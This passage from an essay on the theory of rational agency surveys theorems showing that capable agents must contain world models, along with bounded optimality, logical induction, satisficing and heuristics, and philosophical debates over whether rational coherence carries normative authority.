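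Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can derive any bound on a transition probability from the choices of an agent like this. They consider worlds in which every act has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are consistent with any value of *P* from 0 to 1. Nora's habit of taking the train is similarly uninformative about transition probabilities. A constant policy can be good enough for a single immediate task, but it fails once an agent has to weigh longer plans.

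Savage also inferred probabilities from choices, but these probabilities were the agent's own beliefs, which could be false. One can even fit beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts at random. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so they recover the environment's actual probabilities. They also show that if we know only that the agent does well by the standards of its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes.

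Coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a lamp beside the door always lights at the moment the latch opens. The robot can achieve any goal involving the two if it knows how likely they are to change together, even if it doesn't know whether the latch controls the lamp or the lamp's circuit controls the latch. But if an electrician may disconnect the lamp, the robot needs to know which one controls the other.

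### What it means for an agent to contain a model

The theorem concerns information in the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the agent uses a model to plan. A vast table listing the right act for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, although the table makes no predictions. But filling in the table would require the same information, which is a difficulty for anyone hoping to train a general agent without learning how the world works.

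A more serious doubt is that few tasks in nature or in AI training resemble the goals used in the proof, such as a choice between "at most 27" and "more than 27" openings in fifty pushes. The proof needs only about *n* of these goals for each transition, rather than every goal of depth *n*, but the agent does have to be good at them. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals might have evolved world models because they had to get simple either-or tasks right the first time, perhaps because a mistake could kill them. That would require natural selection to reward choices as finely graded as those in the proof, or success at some other set of tasks that would work as well. They think such sets are likely to exist but leave finding them to future work.

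Richens and colleagues tested whether the procedure works on imperfect agents. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 acts, in which each act could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices on a simpler kind of either-or goal, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. The table gives the average error in the estimates.

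| Goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The estimates were still fairly accurate for the experienced agents. The error also shrank at about the theorem's rate of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret stayed below 0.04.

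But every agent in the experiment learned an explicit world model and planned with it. The results therefore show that the procedure can recover a world model from agents known to have one, but they are no evidence that agents trained without one acquire it. For agents with 500 steps of experience, the error hardly fell as the goals got deeper, presumably because the agents' own models were poor.

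Since the procedure uses only the agent's choices, it could work on an AI system whose internals are secret. The usual alternative is to look for a model in the activity of a neural network, often by training a second program to read it. It can then be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or in the second program. However, an agent that knows a lot but plans badly may appear ignorant if judged only by its choices. Richens and colleagues hope that developers could use extracted models to check the plans of systems that understand their environment better than people do. That would require a much more efficient procedure than the current one, which was tested on 20 states.

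### Agents that act at random or see only part of the world

The 2025 theorem covers agents that see the full state of their environment and never choose at random. Cifuentes (2026) removes both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The restrictions are connected because an agent that can't see where it is may do better by acting at random. For example, a robot might have to turn left in one room and then right in an identical-looking second room to get out. If it always responds to the same sight in the same way, it never gets out, but if it tosses a coin at each turn, it eventually does.

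An agent's choices reveal less about what it knows if it chooses at random. If the robot presses each button half the time, it has at least half the best possible chance of success whatever the door is like. An agent with a failure rate of one half may therefore know nothing about the door, and Cifuentes's theorem requires a failure rate below one half. His bound on the error is also looser. For fifty pushes and a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.11 at a failure rate of zero and 0.18 at a failure rate of 0.4.

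The theorem still holds if the agent sees only part of its environment, or even none of it, because the goals in the proof require almost no observation. The robot has to press the right button first. After that it can act at random, because it will eventually have pushed the door fifty times, and the goal sets no deadline. It may achieve the goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

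The result also depends on the goals being defined over the real states of the world. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and everything looks the same to it, the agent can be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open what one could recover from an agent with such goals. That question is more natural for most purposes, since designers usually train and test agents on results that somebody can observe.

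Cifuentes makes more progress on the strangeness of the goals. "Exactly 25 openings in fifty pushes" covers more than 100 trillion possible orders of success and failure, and in Richens and colleagues' proof each order counts as a separate way to achieve the goal. Cifuentes needs only goals that offer a choice of two sequences, much like the runs in the experiments. A perfect robot prefers two openings in a row to a single failure only if *P*² is greater than 1 − *P*, so *P* must be above about 0.62. By varying the lengths of the two runs, an observer can narrow *P* down further. The error then shrinks as (log *n*)/*n*, which is faster than 1/√*n*.

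### What an agent has to remember

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent's average regret over a set of tests is low, not that it is competent at every goal. This weaker assumption is closer to what anyone could measure. The theorem then limits the average error of the estimates over all transitions. More pushes still improve the estimates, but this limit never falls below the average regret, because an agent can have low average regret while knowing nothing about a few parts of its environment.

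Nayebi treats every test as a bet with two sides. Suppose one side wins with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. The margin, or distance from an even chance, is 0.25. If the agent takes the worse side with probability *w*, its chance of winning falls from 0.75 to 0.75 − 0.5*w*. The regret is this drop divided by the best possible chance, so it equals 0.5*w*/0.75, or two thirds of *w*. For any margin γ, the regret is *w* × *c*(γ), where *c*(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). Low regret therefore means that the agent seldom takes the worse side unless the two sides are nearly even.

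This leads to a theorem about memory. Suppose the robot reaches a junction that looks the same whether it came from the loading bay or the offices. Turning left leads to a free charging point with probability 0.75 if it came from the loading bay and 0.25 if it came from the offices. We ask the robot to bet on whether turning left will work. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two histories, it has to bet "yes" with the same probability *q* after both. It then bets on the less likely outcome with probability 1 − *q* after the loading bay and *q* after the offices, which averages one half whatever *q* is.

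Let *m* be the chance that an evaluation both picks two histories that the agent has wrongly merged and gives it a test on which they call for opposite bets. Nayebi's theorem is that

average regret ≥ *m* × *c*(γ)/2.

With a margin of 0.25, *c*(γ) is two thirds. If the agent fails to distinguish histories in this way in 30% of the evaluation, its regret is at least 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.10. An agent with lower regret must distinguish at least some of those histories.

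Bets of this kind don't reveal how likely an event is, because a robot that always bets correctly on "yes" might think the chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi therefore also lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, like the draw of numbered tickets we compared with Nora's bet on a jam. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced from 5% to 95%, the choices of an agent with no regret reveal the probability to within about 5 percentage points on average.

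The tests also have to vary. If "yes" is nearly always the right answer, an agent that always bets "yes" will have low regret without remembering anything, which is the good regulator problem again. Nayebi rules this out by requiring that "yes" and "no" each be clearly the better bet reasonably often.

The causal knowledge that success requires is also limited. Suppose the robot flips a switch up or down and a light comes on half the time either way. In one world, a hidden coin toss decides whether the light comes on, whatever the switch's position. In another, heads turns the light on if the switch is up, and tails turns it on if the switch is down. The robot has the same chances in both worlds, so it will do equally well. But if it flipped the switch up and the light came on, the light would also have come on with the switch down in the first world, but not in the second. Nayebi concludes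 that even a perfect agent may know the likely results of its acts without knowing what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Some of his other conclusions go beyond what he proves. He proves that if the tests fall into separate groups, a low-regret agent must keep the distinctions that each group requires, and he calls this informational modularity. But an agent could meet this requirement while storing all the distinctions together in one memory, with no separate modules. He also proves that if the best bets depend on some lasting background condition, the agent must keep track of that condition. He compares this to how hunger or mood affects behaviour, but does not claim that such an agent feels anything.

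### The tasks decide which distinctions matter

Nayebi's theorems imply that an agent must remember some differences between histories. Under a further corollary, which ones it must remember depends on the tests. Suppose the robot reaches the junction in the morning or the afternoon, from the loading bay or the offices. If the only test is about the charging point, and the time of day doesn't affect it, the robot needs only two groups of histories, one for each place it came from. If there is also a test on whether the lift is busy, which it usually is in the afternoon but seldom in the morning, the robot needs four groups.

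Suppose two agents of any design have regret that approaches zero on the same tests. Suppose also that each has a minimal memory, meaning that it merges any two histories that call for the same confident bets on every test. Nayebi proves that both agents must then divide the histories into the same groups, which are determined by the tests alone. Their memories may look different, but we could translate each state of one into a state of the other.

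The corollary needs another strong assumption, that if two histories differ in any of their confident bets, there is some test on which they call for *opposite* confident bets. It covers only histories in the evaluation. Nayebi offers the result as one reason why neural networks with different designs, and even brains, often come to represent things similarly. How well it explains the similarity depends on whether real networks have anything like a minimal memory, and a large network has room for many distinctions that no task requires.

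The same reasoning applies to Nora's table. Distinguishing crawls from standstills changed her choice when the chance of a jam was 0.35. When the chance is 0.2, the distinction only raises the expected utility of driving from 8 to 8.6, and she should drive either way. If she only ever faced this choice with a 0.2 chance of a jam, she could succeed without knowing that slow crawls exist.

Agents may also manage without most of a world model. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) consider robots that move blocks on a table. Engineers usually give such a robot abstract acts, such as picking up the orange block, and a ready-made routine for each, rather than have it plan the angle of each joint. Each abstract act has an intent, a probability distribution over the trajectories that should result. An act is an affordance in a given state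 if what happens there is close enough to the intent. Picking up the block is an affordance when the gripper is next to the block, but not when it is across the room and would close on nothing.

Khetarpal and her co-authors prove that an agent that achieves a set of intents given in language must have a *partial* world model. This model predicts the results of the abstract actions that the intents concern, and it need not cover everything else the agent could do. Some intents, such as grasping a block with nothing on top of it, can be achieved in nearly every task the agent might face, so what the agent knows about them carries over between tasks.

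This result comes closest to a theory of which abstractions an agent should use, but Khetarpal and colleagues still start from predefined abstract acts and intents. The other theorems also rely on terms that the theorist supplies. Richens and colleagues, like Cifuentes, start with a given list of states and acts, while Nayebi starts with a given set of possible observations and tests. The theorems can then establish how accurately an agent must predict things in those terms, or which of the given distinctions it must preserve.

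The vocabulary used to describe the environment affects which agents count as competent. If the theorist records the sticky door only as open or shut, a robot that gets through doors reliably may do well at every goal. If the theorist records the door's angle to the nearest degree, the goals include leaving it at 37 degrees more than twenty times in fifty pushes, and the same robot may be very bad at that. The theorem of 2025 would then justify attributing a model of the door to the robot under the first description but not under the second, and it provides no basis for preferring either description.

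## Rationality for agents with limited time and memory

In the theorems about world models, a robot's failure rate depends on which buttons it presses, not on how long it takes to choose, so a robot that calculated for a century before each press could still have a failure rate of zero. Decision theory also makes no allowance for the time a calculation takes. Nora can work out her table over breakfast, but the rule of maximising expected utility would be the same if the table had a billion rows and she still had to leave at eight.

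### What the ideal theories assume about thinking

One assumption is that thinking takes no time. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) contrasts a perfectly rational agent, which takes the best action at every moment, with a program that eventually finds what would have been the best action when it started deliberating. AI researchers had mostly studied the second kind. A chess program of this kind chooses the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and so lose on time.

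The other assumption is logical omniscience. In the standard logic of knowledge, agents know every logical truth and everything that follows from what they know (Halpern and Pucella, *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*). Probability theory similarly requires that if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who can't predict a computer's output. She may be unsure because the output depends on a coin toss she didn't see, or because it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which she hasn't worked out. Probability theory allows only the first kind of uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, so she must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

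The Dutch-book argument has the same flaw. A bookmaker who knows one mathematical fact that Nora doesn't can sell her a bet that is certain to lose. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues conclude in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that only a logically omniscient person could avoid every Dutch book.

Omniscience can even lead to contradiction. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a sure payment of ½ and an option that pays 1 if the agent's own program takes the sure payment in this situation, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent knows which option it will take. If it will take the sure payment, the other option pays 1, so it should take that instead. If it will take the other option, that option pays 0, so it should take the sure payment. The agent therefore cannot both know its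 choice in advance and choose what it knows to be best here.

### Stopping when an option is good enough

Satisficing, which Simon published in 1955, works as a stopping rule in which an agent looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches its aspiration level. Suppose Nora is selling her car. Offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between £4,000 and £5,000, each costs her £20 in time and advertising, and she can't go back to one she has refused.

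| Accepts any offer of at least | Offers needed, on average | Average price | Average left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4,000 | 1 | £4,500 | £4,480 |
| £4,500 | 2 | £4,750 | £4,710 |
| £4,800 | 5 | £4,900 | £4,800 |
| £4,950 | 20 | £4,975 | £4,575 |

The best level is £4,800. Holding out for nearly the highest possible price is only a little better than taking the first offer.

Nora would have to know the range of offers and do some calculus to find the figure of £4,800. Simon's seller needs neither, because she starts with a rough figure, raises it if good offers come easily and lowers it if they don't. If she starts at £4,500 and never adjusts, she loses £90 compared with the best rule, but she only has to make one comparison per offer.

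Russell and Subramanian grant that satisficing describes some real decision-makers well, and that for certain problems one can calculate the best aspiration level. But they object that calculating that level tunes one number in an agent whose design is otherwise fixed, and doesn't explain how a limited agent should be built.

### The best program instead of the best act

Bounded optimality is an alternative to perfect rationality for agents with limited time and memory. Let *V* be the average utility an agent achieves over the environments it may face. A perfectly rational agent responds to what it perceives in whatever conceivable way gives the highest *V*. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that gives the highest *V* of those its machine can run. A program's running time affects its *V*, because acting late can have different results from acting promptly.

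Suppose a machine has three procedures for choosing an act. The quick one takes 2 seconds and gives a result worth 0.2 on average, the medium one takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds for 0.7. The machine must act at a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. It then uses the result of the best procedure it has finished, and scores nothing if it has finished none. Running the slow procedure alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because the machine has time to finish it only 30% of the time. The last column gives the same calculation for a machine twice as fast.

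| Program | Value | Value at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Medium only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.21 | 0.455 |

On the original machine, the best programs never finish the procedure that gives the best answers. On the faster one, they depend on it.

Judging programs instead of acts sets a standard that an agent can meet. The best act may be impossible for any program to find in time, but some program is always the best available. Of all the chess programs that fit in eight megabytes, at least one has the highest average score under tournament conditions on a given computer, even if nobody knows which. This standard also changes how we judge particular acts. If the deadline happens to come at 9.9 seconds, the medium procedure gives a worse answer than the slow one would have, but the agent has no fault to correct.

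Limits can also change which behaviour is rational in games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When players without such limits know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is constant betrayal. Abraham Neyman found that players whose memory is small enough relative to the number of rounds also have an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

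Russell and Subramanian tested their approach on a simulated mail sorter, which had to read each letter's postcode before the next letter arrived. The designer could choose from 40 neural networks, with slower ones reading more accurately. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks achieved about 7% more utility per second than the best single network, with no extra hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became less regular.

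### Deciding how long to decide

The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that agents should maximise expected utility after allowing for the time and effort they spend deliberating. This leads to a regress. To decide whether to spend another five minutes on the traffic reports, Nora has to estimate how likely they are to change her mind, which also takes time. She could then ask whether that estimate is worth making, and so on. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best sequence of calculations is often harder than the original decision.

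They reply that someone else can do this work in advance. The mail sorter's designer works out the sequence of networks once, and the machine follows it for every letter without considering how long to think. Even with the networks arranged in order of quality, 40 of them allow about a trillion sequences, but the designer's algorithm finds the best one in roughly a million steps. If the designer doesn't know what deadlines to expect, a general-purpose construction can run in turn the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program made for the actual deadlines.

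Natural selection can produce workable habits about when to stop deliberating, without anyone having to work them out. Animals that hesitate too long get eaten, as do some that act without looking first, and the survivors are those whose habits work well enough. As with other selection arguments, this requires the losses to be large enough and the situations to recur.

Oesterheld and colleagues object to this reply that designing a bounded-optimal agent is hard in general, and that a designer may face the same paradoxes as the agent if the environment responds to the design. The reply also does little for a person who is already in the middle of a decision. In Bermúdez's terms, bounded optimality can assess Nora's habit of checking the traffic for two minutes, but it can't guide her in choosing a habit unless she has time to compare them. The regress therefore refutes the demand that an agent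 justify every stretch of thinking by earlier thinking, but some stopping rules are still better than others.

### Standards for unfinished calculations

Bounded optimality doesn't explain what someone should believe about a digit of π that she hasn't calculated. Logical induction addresses this by weakening the Dutch-book test until a limited reasoner can pass it. It treats the reasoner's probability for each mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner updates these prices every day, while a slow theorem-prover adds to the list of proven statements. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling the shares, and it exploits the reasoner if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses do not. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it. Polynomial time means roughly that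 the trader's daily computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed.

This condition implies that every price converges. If the price of some statement swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could make unlimited money by repeatedly buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability.

Prices must also become accurate faster than proofs are found. Suppose a simple program produces one true statement a day, and each proof takes years to find. If new statements always cost 90 cents, a trader could buy a share in each and eventually make 10 cents on every share. So the price of each day's new statement must approach $1 as the days pass, long before that statement is proved. Likewise, if the late digits of π are too hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as *n* grows.

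Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a reasoner can exist by constructing one. Their algorithm combines all the traders, each with a limited budget, into a single trader. On day *n*, the algorithm searches for prices at which this trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the trader's total gain stays below $1.

These guarantees describe only the limit, as the number of days goes to infinity. A reasoner could assign absurd probabilities for the first million days and still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical, with poor bounds on how quickly its beliefs improve and no method for choosing which questions to work on.

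Oesterheld and colleagues extend the idea from beliefs to choices. Their agent faces one decision after another, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. To count as a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, it must meet two conditions:

- Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run.
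- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice, and the total shortfall between promise and reward in those tests must grow without limit.

Suppose that in every round the agent can take 0.6 for certain or bet on a new, remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. Ordinary decision theory requires it to calculate the digit, which it can't do. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6. The sure payment always yields that amount, so from some round on the agent must estimate its reward at 0.6 or more. Since it may not overestimate, it must also earn 0.6 on average. Betting on digits it can't predict earns only 0.5 on average, so it has to take the sure payment in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If the sure payment were 0.4, hypotheses that recommend betting and promise slightly less than 0.5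 would lead it to bet on the digits instead.

In the paradoxical choice described earlier, the same reasoning leads the agent to almost always take the sure ½. If it faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, it learns to take one box.

Such an agent can choose its actions by auction. Hypotheses bid for control of each decision, and the winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that overestimate their rewards run out of money. A small allowance, which shrinks over time, lets them bid again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it judges. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, it can't meet the standard for every hypothesis that runs within the agent's own time limit.

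Unlike bounded optimality, this standard doesn't guarantee how well an agent performs on a given machine, but someone can construct an agent that meets it for any sequence of decisions. However, the agent aims only at the reward in the current round, and the standard doesn't constrain even its first thousand bets on π.

### Human shortcuts as good use of a limited mind

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned bounded optimality into a method for psychology in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). The researcher specifies a problem the mind has to solve and the mental operations available to it, then works out which strategy has the highest expected utility after subtracting a penalty for time and effort. If people behave differently, the researcher revises the assumptions about their limits and tries again. Ortega's *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with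 Unknown Environments* (2010) expresses the penalty in terms of information. Other work applies the approach to choosing a simplified world model.

One application is to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the number they started from. Suppose someone's first guess is off by 16 minutes and each adjustment halves the error, so the first four adjustments remove 8, 4, 2 and 1 minutes. If the effort of each adjustment is as bad as 3 minutes of error, she should stop after two, still 4 minutes off in the direction of her first guess. If her time mattered less or errors mattered more, she should adjust further.

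Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested this prediction in two experiments, published in 2018. They controlled what participants knew about the quantities they had to estimate, let them take as long as they liked, and independently varied the penalties for time and for errors. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high, whether they had produced the anchor themselves or the experimenters had supplied it. This is good evidence that people trade accuracy against time, but weaker evidence that they do so optimally, since a much cruder response to the two penalties would move their estimates in the same directions.

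It is also unclear what such a model implies about the mind. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, considers a diner who slightly prefers aubergine to Xi'an noodles, but leans towards the noodles on noticing that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less. Andrew Howes and colleagues explain such reversals by supposing that she has stable preferences but only noisy access to them, so seeing that the Xi'an noodles clearly beat a similar dish gives her evidence of how much she likes them. Aronowitz shows that one can keep the mathematics and say instead that her preferences are her dispositions to come up with one ranking or another. Her preferences themselves would then vary, rather than being orderly preferences that she reasons well about. No experiment on her choices will distinguish these two readings.

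### A law to approximate, or one tool among several?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule may be more accurate than a complicated one, so shortcuts need not trade accuracy for effort. On his account of ecological rationality, a rule is rational if it fits the environment in which someone uses it. His best-known example is take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person using this rule first checks the most reliable clue, such as whether one is a capital. If that clue distinguishes the cities, they answer without checking any others. Otherwise, they go to the next clue.

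In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, a statistical method that estimates a weight for every clue. They used 20 real data sets on subjects such as city populations and school drop-out rates. Each method learned from half of the cases and then predicted the other half.

| | Clues used, on average | Correct on the cases it learned from | Correct on new cases |
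|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known cases better but predicted new ones less accurately, because some of its weights reflected chance patterns in a small sample. Gigerenzer concludes that maximising expected utility suits what Savage called small worlds, where all the options, outcomes and probabilities are known. In other situations, he considers it one of several tools that agents need skill to choose between.

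Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018) that the mathematics of ideal reasoning applies to limited agents whether or not they can calculate with it. He compares it to the fact that, in an ordinary maze, the shortest path from A to C is never longer than the shortest path from A to C through B. This is true even for a walker who has no map or has to take a longer route to avoid stairs.

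The experiment doesn't refute him, because regression isn't ideal reasoning. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that take-the-best reaches the same conclusions as a Bayesian with an extremely strong prior assumption about the clues. In their tests, the best predictions came from milder priors, which gave some information less weight without ignoring it. This result counts in favour of a law. But someone who doesn't know which prior fits her environment can't use it, and take-the-best still gets most of the accuracy from two or three clues.

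Gigerenzer has the stronger position on the separate question of whether limited agents should try to approximate the ideal. In Russell and Subramanian's example, replacing the medium procedure with the one that gives better answers lowered the agent's value from 0.25 to 0.21. They suspect that programs built to eventually find the ideal answer are a poor starting point for building good limited agents. Aronowitz adds that we may be unable to say which of two imperfect agents is closer to the ideal until we specify the environments that matter. Bounded optimality still uses expected utility to compare programs, but the best program may never calculate it.

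## How the three kinds of theory fit together and why they take the world model as given

Bounded optimality ranks programs by average utility, a standard from decision theory. Selection theorems need not mention utility, since a theorist can use survival or wealth as the selection criterion.

| | Takes as given | Derives | Where its "should" comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | States, outcomes and the agent's preferences | Probabilities, utilities and the act with the highest expected utility | Consistency among preferences |
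| Selection theorems | A class of environments and a process that rewards some kind of success | The kinds of agent that do well or last | Nowhere, unless someone adds that an agent ought to succeed by that measure |
| Bounded rationality | A limited machine or mind, the situations it may face and a measure of success | The best program, stopping rule or shortcut | The best use of limited resources |

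If the axioms of decision theory gave nobody a reason to maximise expected utility, a designer would need another argument for choosing the program with the highest average utility. Selection theorems give decision theory less support than it gives the designer. Kelly's gamblers end up acting as if they maximise expected log wealth, but a market whose traders have different aims may act like a committee, making choices that no single utility function fits.

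The theories can also conflict over the same agent. Under decision theory, a gambler who values every pound equally, and so stakes everything on each favourable bet, is not irrational, but hardly any gamblers who bet this way will have money left after a few weeks.

### Is a violated axiom a reason to change?

Philosophers distinguish structural rationality, coherence among a person's attitudes, from substantive rationality, responding properly to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) lists cyclic preferences as a structural failing, along with contradictory beliefs and intending an end without intending the means one believes necessary.

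We can recognise a structural failing without knowing much about the options. The trader with cyclic preferences is incoherent whether her options are houses or holidays. But for the same reason, transitivity is little help to her in deciding what to change. She could break the cycle by giving up any one of the three preferences, and the axiom is no guide to which. McNeil's subjects had the same trouble when they learned that their answers conflicted.

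This is the wide-scope reading, on which a requirement only forbids a combination of attitudes. On the narrow-scope reading, rationality requires anyone with certain attitudes to have a particular further one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ava, an environmentalist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. On the narrow reading, rationality requires her to intend to do it, while on the wide reading she can also become coherent by dropping the belief.

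If rational requirements always came with reasons, the narrow reading would let Ava give herself a reason to kill everyone just by adopting a terrible belief. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that the wide reading has the same problem, although it seems to avoid it. If a reason to achieve something is also a reason to take any step that would achieve it, then a reason to be coherent is a reason for Ava to intend to kill everyone, because that intention would make her coherent. Some philosophers reject the principle that a reason to achieve something extends to any such step.

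In "Why Be Rational?" (2005), Niko Kolodny asked what reason anyone has to be coherent as such. We normally form attitudes by thinking about what they concern. Nora's reason for believing the bridge is jammed is the rain, and her reason for wanting the job is the work. Coherence with her other attitudes seems the wrong kind of reason for her to hold a belief or preference. Kolodny concluded that we do not always have a reason to be structurally rational.

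He then had to explain why irrationality looks like a fault. On his transparency account, a person who violates a rational requirement is going against what she believes she has conclusive reason to do or think, so the requirement seems to her to have authority. Jason Bridges argues in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* that this explanation fails. One problem is that we also criticise other people as irrational, and their beliefs about their own reasons don't explain why our criticism should carry any weight. The account also seems not to cover the cyclic trader, who may have no beliefs about what she ought to prefer.

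Other philosophers have tried to ground a reason to be coherent in something coherence helps us do, such as govern our own lives or make ourselves intelligible to others. They have to show both that coherence is always necessary for that goal and that everyone always has reason to pursue it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no proposal that has clearly shown both. For decision theorists, a natural candidate for the goal is avoiding exploitation. But many philosophers regard a money pump as a symptom of irrationality, and doubt that someone is irrational because she could suffer a loss that would require an exploiter who knew her whole mind and that will almost certainly never happen.

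In *The Normativity of Rationality*, Benjamin Kiesewetter rejects structural requirements and explains incoherence in terms of ordinary reasons. On his view, an incoherent person always has at least one attitude that her reasons don't support. This fits the trader well if it is impossible for A to be better than B, B better than C and C better than A. At least one of her preferences is then mistaken, and that is her reason to change it.

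It fits less well when an agent's reasons permit more than one ranking. Suppose the woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album has reasons that let her rank either one higher, even if a dollar is added to the egg. She might then prefer the album to the egg plus a dollar, the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, and the egg alone to the album. These preferences form a cycle, but her reasons permit each one, so none is a mistake by itself.

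Kiesewetter answers a similar problem about intentions by arguing that people who keep intentions they won't carry out are liable to waste resources. The same kind of answer would work for the woman with the egg only if somebody might offer her the trades that cost her money. Her reason to change does seem to come from that risk, but this makes it weaker and more dependent on circumstances than the axiom suggests.

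People may also have more reason to follow some axioms than others. In *Normative Models and Their Success*, Beck and Jahn (2021) separate the assumptions of a model that people have reason to live up to from those that merely simplify the mathematics. Of the four axioms, they think only transitivity can confidently be placed in the first group. Independence is disputed. They treat continuity as a mathematical convenience, and they think completeness, in most applications, misdescribes people who find some options incomparable. Gustafsson would disagree about completeness, which he defends with a money pump argument.

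Beck and Jahn ask what could justify using a model with false assumptions about people to advise them. In a 2001 study, Han Bleichrodt and colleagues asked participants to compare treatments that would certainly add some years to their lives with treatments that might add years or might kill them at once. They fitted a realistic psychological model to each person's answers, then derived an expected-utility model from it to work out how that person *should* have ranked the treatments.

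Beck and Jahn tentatively suggest that such a model captures a pattern in judgements we already have good reason to accept, and extends it to cases where we are unsure. The model's advice then depends on our independent reasons for accepting those judgements. Someone who rejects the model's ranking after careful thought may have found a case where the pattern does not hold, rather than made a mistake.

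### Does survival make a trait one that an agent ought to have?

When Ruth bet too boldly, Tom ended up with nearly everything, though he wrongly thought the coin was fair. If Ruth had bet in proportion to the true odds, Tom would have lost his share of the market with the same belief and the same evidence. His survival depends on how his rivals bet, which has no bearing on whether his belief is reasonable, so it would be strange to conclude from his success that he ought to think the coin is fair.

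Someone who wants what the process rewards can still use a selection theorem as a guide, as a gambler who wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run can use the Kelly rule. The theorem shows which means will work, but the "should" comes from the requirement to intend the necessary means to one's ends, which is a requirement of structural rationality. The gambler could also satisfy that requirement by giving up her aim, so Kolodny's question comes up again.

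Selection sometimes serves the aim of someone other than the agent being selected. The engineer who scraps badly designed floor-cleaning robots has a good reason to prefer a robot with stable goals, because she wants clean floors, but that doesn't give the robot a reason to have stable goals. A selection theorem may therefore help a designer decide what to build even if no agent ought to become what the theorem describes.

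### Could agency itself supply the authority?

Constitutivists hope to find norms that apply to people simply because they are agents. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard argues that to act is to make oneself the cause of some end. Anyone who acts must therefore take effective means to that end, and her action must come from her as a whole, not merely from some force at work in her. On this view, someone who wills an end but ignores the means is failing at what she is trying to do, so she can't dismiss the norm as an outside standard.

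Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines someone who is content to be a "shmagent", a creature much like an agent but without whatever the constitutivist takes to be essential to agency. The rules of chess matter only to people who have a reason to play chess. Likewise, Enoch argues, the norms of agency have authority over her only if she has a reason to be an agent, and facts about what agency is don't give her one.

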